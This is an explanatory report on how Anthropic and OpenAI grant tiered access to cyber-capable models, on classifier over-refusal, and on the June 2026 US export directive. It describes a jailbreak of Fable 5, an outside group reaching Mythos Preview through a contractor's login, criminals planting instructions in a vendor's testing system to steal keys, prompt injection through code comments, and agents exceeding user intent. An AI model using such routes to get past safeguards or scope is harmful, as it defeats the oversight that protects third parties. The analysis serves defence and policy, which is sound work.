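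OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in real software. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine, and Google fixed the problem after OpenAI reported it. In a popular operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine, the model found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges. OpenAI did not say how many of these flaws Sol would have found.

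Besides misuse, fewer refusals carry the risk that an AI agent will go beyond what its user intended. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor trained to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope a researcher sets. Penetration testers have to stay in scope because another machine on the network may belong to someone who never agreed to a test.

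### Permissions for each model and tier

In June, OpenAI had three levels of cyber access, all based on GPT-5.5. Its current table covers at least 12 models, and a customer's tier does not have the same effect on all of them:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
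| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for members of Red-approved organisations | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
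| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A defender with Blue access has to choose between GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals and the newer GPT-6.2 Sol with the same safeguards as the public. Only Red access provides the newer model with reduced refusals. As OpenAI releases stronger general models and reserves reduced safeguards on them for Red, Blue access becomes less valuable unless OpenAI later extends those reduced safeguards to Blue.

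The exception in the middle of the table is for an employee with Blue access whose organisation also has Red approval. That employee can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but an independent researcher with Blue access cannot. OpenAI probably makes this distinction because it has already vetted the organisation to the higher standard.

Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users must then turn it on themselves, and requests sent while it is off get standard safeguards. On the API, a program specifies the model and the access tier separately, so choosing the Red tier does not also select a Cyber model. This lets testers keep the standard safeguards for ordinary work, but it also means that many unexpected refusals could be due to someone forgetting to turn Daybreak on.

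Anthropic's arrangement is simpler for the customer. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines which activities its classifiers allow.

### One scan in Claude Security

Pogorelec notes that a company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 examine its code through Claude Security, even if it has never applied to the Cyber Verification Program.

An administrator turns on Claude Security, and a developer selects the program's source code repository. Mythos reads the code and traces how data moves through it. In this example, it finds a page that checks whether a patient has logged in but not whether the requested record belongs to that patient. By changing a number in the web address, one patient could read another's file. Anthropic says that conventional scanners, which compare code with known patterns, often miss this kind of broken access control.

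Claude re-examines a finding and tries to disprove it before the developer sees it, because false findings waste the time of the people who have to check them. If Claude can't disprove the finding, the developer receives a description with a standard weakness category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix.

The developer then opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the repair. Anthropic limits Mythos to the scan, so interactive patching runs on whatever models the customer already has. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Claude looks for the cause of the flaw and for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. It then writes a small correction and a test that will show if the flaw returns. A person has to review and approve the patch before anyone can apply it.

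The developer cannot at any stage ask Mythos to write a program that downloads every patient's file. The company gets the repair it needs without adding another account that someone could steal to gain direct access to the model.

### Products and services for other customers

Security firms can also put Mythos to work for their own clients. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements by who can steer the model and what they see:

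- In a managed service, the arrangement that the five-person testing firm would need, the client sees only results that the firm's staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, the client uses software that runs the model for a fixed defensive purpose, such as ranking security alerts. The client cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as a security chatbot that passes their questions to the model.

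Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and constrained products, each of which needs separate approval. Constrained products are limited to the abilities of Defense Access and require data retention. Unconstrained products are not yet available. The restrictions increase when there is less human review, which is sensible because an expert who checks every report can notice a client's suspicious requests.

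OpenAI provides access for customer-facing work through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, IBM, Cisco and NCC Group. They can use Blue or Red, depending on the work, in products, managed services and individual client projects. Including Red was a considerable expansion, since in June OpenAI had let partners build only its general model into their offerings.

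Under both companies' rules, access to the model stays with the approved firm. OpenAI is vaguer than Anthropic about what the client may do. It says safeguards "can include" defined scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work, and does not publish a distinction like Anthropic's between constrained and unconstrained products. A firm planning a chatbot knows that Anthropic will currently refuse it, but would have to ask OpenAI.

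### What a vulnerability finding gives away

Customers with indirect access don't receive exploits, but the findings they receive are already useful to an attacker. Each finding includes the flaw's location, its severity and a suggested fix. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a patch, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox. Someone who gets a finding from Mythos could have another model or a skilled colleague build the exploit.

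If the flaw is in a company's private code, the danger is fairly small, since the company has a strong reason to fix it and outsiders may never see the code. The danger is greater with open-source software, because a customer could copy a popular library into a repository, scan it and learn of a flaw that affects thousands of other organisations. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code the customer owns, but did not explain in its August announcement how it would check ownership. Honest companies also have good reason to scan libraries they don't own, because their products depend on them.

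The customer also controls some of what the model reads. Even if the product has no prompt box, someone could try to steer the scan by putting instructions in the code's comments. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task. A fixed output format also helps, because a report with a category, a rating and a patch leaves less room for a complete attack than an open-ended conversation.

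How much an attacker would gain from Mythos depends on what it finds that public models miss. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos discovered had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. The firm did not publish its method, so this is only a rough indication. If the figure is right, an attacker could have found most of the flaws with other frontier models, and restricting Mythos is worthwhile because of the rest. Defenders also most need to hear about those remaining flaws, since the other models missed them. Giving customers findings while withholding exploits seems a reasonable compromise, provided they can patch quickly.

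### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

The public safeguards caused problems for defenders as soon as Fable 5 was released. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These requests were benign under Anthropic's definitions.

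Anthropic had expected some of this. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get past its classifiers, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The company added a classifier at the end of June to stop a reported way around the safeguards, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

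If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that users send 100,000 security requests and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will block 99 dangerous requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks will be mistakes. Such mistakes make it hard for a developer to keep public safeguards both strict and convenient, which is why it helps to know who is sending a request.

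Anthropic reported that a classifier triggered, rightly or wrongly, in roughly 5% of all sessions. SecurityBrief US quoted a practitioner who mistook this figure for a false-positive rate and had seen many more legitimate security requests blocked in testing.

Anthropic says that in September its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, model development and attempts to copy the model's abilities, the three areas where it charges for requests blocked before any output. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point, so the false-positive rate for cybersecurity must have been higher, though Anthropic does not give it.

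Waiting for narrower biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Legitimate and harmful requests are hard to tell apart, and the post gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request about the toxin could come from either a drug developer or a poisoner. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which mainly helped people with everyday health questions.

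In early testing in Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. A classifier could also block fewer requests by missing more attacks, so its robustness has to be tested too. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks they eliminated were probably unnecessary.

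People without approval can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can scan source code for flaws and help sort security issues. Requests for exploits, penetration tests or scans of compiled programs may still go to Opus 4.8. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to check code before releasing it.

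Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval does not fully solve this problem. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still stop permitted work in any tier, and OpenAI says that some safeguards can apply even under Red. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete 42.7% of the advanced requests, although OpenAI had built the model for vetted specialists. Researchers complained about persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained the model's successor partly in response. Neither company publishes how often its safeguards interrupt approved customers in real work, a figure that would help security teams decide whether to spend weeks on an application.

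## Access across borders and the role of governments

The US government can forbid Anthropic or OpenAI to give a foreign customer access to a model, even if the customer meets all of the company's conditions. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Public access to Fable 5 returned within three weeks, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no confirmed access to Mythos 5 until September.

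### What a border adds

Export control law lets a government require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. With hosted access, only prompts and answers cross the border, but the government can still treat a foreigner's use of the model as an export. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer at a water company in Texas may therefore need a licence to use a controlled model, even if the employer, the laptop and the servers are all American.

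Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for business customers, points out that this can affect people who never log in to the model. If the engineer's coding tool, an AI agent or a customer database with a built-in assistant automatically sends requests to a controlled model, the employer may have made a deemed export without noticing. To comply, a company has to know which of its systems call the model and which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates use those systems.

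A rule about nationality applies to the user wherever the servers are, so a European bank cannot avoid it by picking servers in the EU, though doing so may satisfy a regulator who cares where the bank's data goes. When Anthropic withdrew the two models, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

Other laws also differ between countries. A 30-day record of prompts may be acceptable to an American manufacturer but unlawful for a foreign hospital that must keep patient records in its own country. A customer's government may also force the customer to share its account or the exploits it has produced. Anthropic gave this risk as one of its reasons for refusing applicants in October. If the order is secret, the developer may never find out, and even if it does, closing the account will not recover the exploits.

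The customer faces a similar risk from the developer's government. A Spanish utility that has built its security testing around Mythos could suddenly lose access to the model because of a U.S. government decision in which neither the utility nor Spain had a say.

### The countries and members in the June expansion

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, it said they were based in more than 15 countries but did not list the countries. It also declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

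The fullest public list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which got it from one unnamed person. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* gives nine European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK), three Asian ones (India, Japan and South Korea), and Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The list names 15 countries, and the expansion also covered organisations in the US, so it fits Anthropic's figure. It includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

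The evidence for individual members varies. CPO Magazine reports that Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, confirmed that they had been admitted. The Financial Times also named the chipmaker SK Hynix and ENISA. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* adds two American companies, Netskope and Rubrik, citing unnamed sources. Anthropic did not confirm any of these names when it announced the expansion.

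Reports conflict on whether ENISA had access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was going to let the agency join. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the June directive then cut ENISA off. But Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reported that the agency had no working access in early June and met Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June to negotiate it. Most likely, Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA but had not yet switched on its access, because new members had to meet the security requirements first and the directive came only ten days after the announcement.

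### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), hours after Anthropic announced the expansion. It told federal agencies to seek voluntary agreements under which developers would let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release. In May, Trump had shelved an earlier version that proposed up to 90 days of testing, according to Durán.

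The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, designates as "covered frontier models" after classified tests. The White House, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also take part in that decision. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that developers work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early. In April, before the order, Anthropic had chosen the first Glasswing partners itself.

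The order also ruled out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or distributing AI models, as K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to require licences for two models, so the order protected developers less than it had seemed to.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company must apply for a licence, case by case, before giving either model to a foreigner anywhere in the world. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on a copy of the letter obtained by Bloomberg, adds that he explicitly included deemed exports. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil penalties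 as well as the criminal charges reported in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew the model worldwide, including for Americans. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

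Anthropic would still find such a rule hard to apply. Its identity check for individuals accepts a driving licence, which usually does not show citizenship, and administrators can add colleagues to an approved account themselves. The company would probably have to rely on each customer to sort its own staff by nationality.

The shutdown also cut off parts of the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report that GovConWire summarises. The agency had received access through Glasswing and had used Mythos in authorised attacks on its own networks to look for weaknesses. The directive did not name the older Mythos Preview, so some other early members kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, Constantin reports. They therefore still had a model at most slightly weaker than Mythos 5, while the public lost Fable 5, which had much stricter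 safeguards.

### The case for the directive and the case against it

Lutnick gave one of the government's reasons in his letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that the models would be used by or diverted to foreign military intelligence services (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Officials were also worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

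A third complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

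The jailbreak is a reason to worry about Fable, which any paying customer could use, but not about Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos for its approved users, so they did not need a jailbreak. Restricting Mythos makes more sense as a way to prevent diversion, because a foreign agency could recruit an employee of an approved company. Even then, nationality is a crude test, because it excludes a loyal Canadian engineer but admits an American who sells secrets.

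Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, suspending Fable did not reduce what an attacker willing to switch models could do.

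Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive.

The best-known outside critic was Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who works for the AI security company Corridor and once ran security at Facebook. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he said that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity believed the government's action had a factual basis. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports his remarks and criticism of the action by a broad group of technology experts. Stamos could not speak for the whole industry, but his objection was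 specific enough that the government could answer it by publishing what the jailbreak had produced.

Officials answered in general terms. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a "cyber weapon", but granted that the warning had some truth. Neither addressed the point that weaker models could do the same things.

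The government had a reasonable case for the order. Within three days of release, Amazon's researchers had got past safeguards that Anthropic had designed to stop exactly this kind of request. Nobody could rule out that weekend that a variation on the technique would draw out something worse. The government may also have had intelligence it could not publish about foreign interest in the models. These points would justify urgent testing and perhaps a short pause on Fable. They do less to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, or why Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific evidence.

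The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls on a particular frontier model. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It had given the government access to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the controls still came as a surprise.

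### Approved customers on both sides

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which ones the government had picked. The clearance reportedly let these organisations' foreign employees use the model too, so they did not have to divide their security teams by nationality.

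The government followed the same reasoning as a trusted access programme when it released the model with fewer safeguards and kept the safer one, Fable, offline, although the order looked odd. It could examine the 100 organisations but did not know who Fable's users were, so protection against misuse of Fable depended entirely on safeguards that Amazon had just bypassed.

Hours before Anthropic announced the clearance, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. The administration had requested this limit but had not ordered it. OpenAI started with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. It thought Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. However, it acknowledged some uncertainty about what people could do by combining Sol with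 other tools.

OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement, saying that such a government access process should not "become the long-term default". It called the restriction a temporary step before wider release in the coming weeks. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but a competitor had just lost two models for two weeks, which must have made refusal less attractive.

The government went further in OpenAI's launch by briefly deciding which businesses could buy an ordinary product before their competitors. Sol was a general model that OpenAI planned to sell to the public, whereas Mythos 5 was a restricted model for security work, so somebody had to choose its users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." The executive order had described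 the trusted partners for such a launch, but the government had not finished the framework and had published no criteria for approval.

### Who got access back, and when

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then, Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report. OpenAI had promised that its restriction on GPT-5.6 would be temporary, and *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article whose publisher discloses a link to Amazon's board, dates the model's wider release to July.

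Foreign Glasswing members did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the public regained access to Fable. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for the other domestic and international partners. In August, Anthropic again described the expansion of Glasswing as a joint effort with the government, aimed at those who protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

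The first clearly dated return of a foreign member came on 10 September, 90 days after the directive, when an EU spokesman said that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the EU had been negotiating for this access. Other foreign members may have returned earlier without announcing it. Anthropic has not published the dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA's wait was typical.

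The law alone does not easily explain the delay, because Anthropic no longer needed an export licence under the June directive once the government had lifted the controls. The company seems to have kept clearing foreign partners with the government as part of a wider understanding. In its 30 June post, it promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help them test those models, and quickly report serious jailbreaks to them. It also agreed to join the government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up by the executive order.

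Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that governments would have a better basis for deciding when to act. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
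- how easily other people can discover it

Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker public models could match the results. A shared scale would make disputes like the one in June easier to settle, but the companies drafting it also sell the models. Anthropic's proposal commits the company to immediate countermeasures against the worst jailbreaks, but it does not set a score at which a government should suspend a model, which was the issue in June.

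### Government review in December 2026

By December, the US government had a published role in only one of Anthropic's three access tiers, the review of applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, what information it passes on, or whether the agency can veto an applicant.

These omissions matter most to foreign applicants. A French grid operator, for example, would have to explain which high-risk attacks it wants to try on its own network, knowing that the US government will take part in the review. Although France and the US are allies, the operator might reasonably ask its own government before sending that explanation.

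Foreign organisations that joined Glasswing before October do not need this review for current models, but may need it for later ones. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

The two lower tiers have made a bigger difference to foreign defenders. Anthropic's published rules for Defense Access and Red Team Access include no US government review and no nationality requirement. A security team in Kenya or Brazil, which were not on the reported June list, can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the same website as an American team. Anthropic may still refuse the application because of local law or the risk of diversion, but the team no longer needs an invitation to Glasswing, and it does not need the Specialized tier for ordinary defence.

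OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak do not include a government review. The June approvals for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to one launch, and OpenAI has not made such approval a standing condition of membership.

Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program does not mention the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, so it gives applicants no reason to think the accord affects their eligibility.

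In a collaborative Specialized Access review, Anthropic makes the decision and the government's advice stays private. A rejected foreign utility would therefore not know whether to send better evidence to Anthropic or ask its own ministry to speak to Washington. The June controls, by contrast, were a formal act by a named official, with a legal basis that Anthropic could have tried to challenge.

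### Public agencies and allied governments

Public agencies, even those that protect a whole country's networks, have had no automatic right to use these models. The NSA received Mythos through Glasswing, a company's programme, then lost part of that access because of an order from another US department. NATO and KISA gained access in the June expansion, two months after the first companies.

The EU's access depended heavily on the company. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the EU while OpenAI was expanding European access, and warned that the gap could leave Europe more exposed to attacks. OpenAI had promised EU bodies its GPT-5.5-Cyber model for testing, according to CPO Magazine. When ENISA confirmed in September that it had access to Mythos 5, it already had OpenAI's latest models,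 including GPT-6 Astra.

A national cyber agency can benefit from a model it does not have. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair a flaw in Windows, every European ministry that installs the patch is safer. But without access, the agency cannot use the model to find flaws in its own government's software that no American vendor is responsible for fixing. It also has to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model is, which makes it harder to decide how urgently to warn hospitals and utilities. These are good reasons to give national cyber agencies early access, under the same security conditions as companies.

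The June directive made no exception for allies, so a British or Japanese user lost access to Fable on the same evening that a Russian user would have. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, describes a renewed push for AI that countries control themselves, with Canada and the EU among those affected. According to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, French politicians from the far-right Jordan Bardella to the far-left Jean-Luc Mélenchon presented the ban as proof that Europe could not depend on foreign companies.

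The European Commission chose to negotiate, at least in public. According to Digital Today, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that stronger models would follow Mythos and that the EU was stepping up talks with like-minded partners, including the US. Negotiating was the quicker way to get access to a model, and it eventually worked for ENISA.

Using both Anthropic and OpenAI protects an agency if one company rejects it or has an outage, but the agency still depends on the US government, which restricted models from both companies in June. A European agency that wants protection from similar restrictions would need a capable model on servers outside US control, either one trained in Europe or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

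## How restricted access can leak

Someone can benefit from a restricted model without passing the developer's checks. They might steal an approved customer's login, get an exploit from someone who has access, or copy the model itself. Once the developer finds out, it can close a stolen account in minutes, but it cannot recall an exploit or a copied model.

| Route | What the outsider gets | How long it lasts | What the developer can undo |
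|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or key | The customer's permissions | Until the credential expires or someone notices | Further use, but not answers already received |
| A supplier's or contractor's access | Whatever the supplier can reach, possibly including unreleased models | Until the developer cuts the supplier off | Further use |
| Insider who shares or resells | Answers to whatever the insider agrees to ask | As long as the account looks normal | Further use, though the seller may return |
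| Compelled access | The customer's permissions and its staff's help | Until the developer finds out | Further use |
| Outputs passed on | A particular exploit or report | Until users install the patch | Nothing directly |
| Distillation | An imitation of some of the model's abilities | Permanently | Nothing once the imitation exists |
| Theft of the weights | The whole model | Permanently | Nothing |
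| Misuse of the general release | The public model, plus anything that gets past its safeguards | Until the developer improves the safeguards or bans the user | Further use |

### The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview

A few outsiders began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing an unnamed person and documents. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

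Its members belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where they hunted for information about unreleased AI models. They used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers had left exposed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes the Bloomberg article at length, describes how they got in:

1. A data breach at Mercor, a training startup that works with several leading AI developers, had revealed the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations.
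2. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, and had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software.
3. The group guessed where Mythos Preview was from the format of the earlier locations, and used that member's access to reach it.

Guessing the model's address should not have been enough to gain access, because an address only tells a program where to send a request. The group also needed a login with permission to use the model. Apparently the contractor's permissions were not limited to the models the contractor had been hired to test. Requiring a separate permission for each model would have kept the group out even with the right address.

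None of the reported steps involved a Glasswing member. Anthropic had chosen those organisations carefully, but outside contractors also need access to test a model and do not go through the customer programme. There had also been an earlier lapse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Fortune first learned of the model because details about it were in a publicly accessible database.

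The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published on 21 April, so it had used the model for at least two weeks. Bloomberg's source said members had sent no cybersecurity prompts and had built things like simple websites, partly to avoid detection. They also claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. Gizmodo noted that outsiders have to take the group's word for how it used the models. If the account is true, it shows that monitoring for dangerous requests will not detect an intruder who asks for a web page.

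Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity went beyond that environment, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The statement did not confirm the guessed address, the two weeks of use or the other models. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

The closest thing to a later check is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with the group's description of itself but is not a finding about the group specifically.

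David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. The April case is weak evidence for that. A foreign intelligence service has far more resources than hobbyists, but the hobbyists succeeded because one of them already had a working login.

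Criminals have also tried to reach unreleased models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms. The group obtained an AI vendor's API keys for several AI providers by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all failed.

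Anthropic says other groups have also sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A developer can make this harder by giving fewer suppliers access, limiting each account to named models and closing it when the work ends. It could also hold suppliers to the security conditions it sets for customers.

### Stolen logins and keys

The available evidence on how long a thief can use a stolen key comes from keys belonging to ordinary customers. Anthropic reports that one group of extortionists stole AI keys during its break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

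Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys in its cyber programme would have cut off the thief who had access for three weeks much sooner. It would have done less against the hacktivist, who had written a tool to find new keys. Anthropic also found fake versions of popular coding tools that collected users' logins, including the new ones users set after a reset. A customer affected by this has to remove the fake tool from the machine as well as change the key.

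Anthropic found only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in these cyber operations. A key with reduced safeguards would be worth more to a thief, and its misuse would be harder to notice. The model's developer expects a penetration testing firm to request exploits, whereas the same requests from a shop's account would look suspicious.

### Insiders, resellers and governments

An approved tester could run other people's requests for a fee. The login, laptop and hardware key would all be genuine, so the developer would have to detect the misuse from an unusual volume of requests or from requests that did not match the tester's job.

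Resellers already sell access to Claude. Anthropic found one ordinary account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. In May it banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied Claude to virologists in places where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

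Identity checks in a trusted access programme should make it harder for attackers to come back. But bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and one of the extortionists, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them.

If a government forces an approved customer to run requests on its behalf, the customer's staff will use their own accounts, so the activity won't look like credential theft. If the customer handles its own misuse alerts under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the same order might forbid it to tell Anthropic about them. The main protection is to consider this risk before approving a customer. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) lists leaks to foreign governments and hackers among the risks of sharing Mythos too widely.

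### Exploits and reports that leave the customer

An exploit works without the model that wrote it. How long it stays useful depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix. In tests that Axios reported in June, Mythos Preview worked on 21 Windows kernel flaws that had become public in January and February. It produced its first proof of concept within 31 minutes and could crash the machine with 18 of the flaws. It also built eight exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

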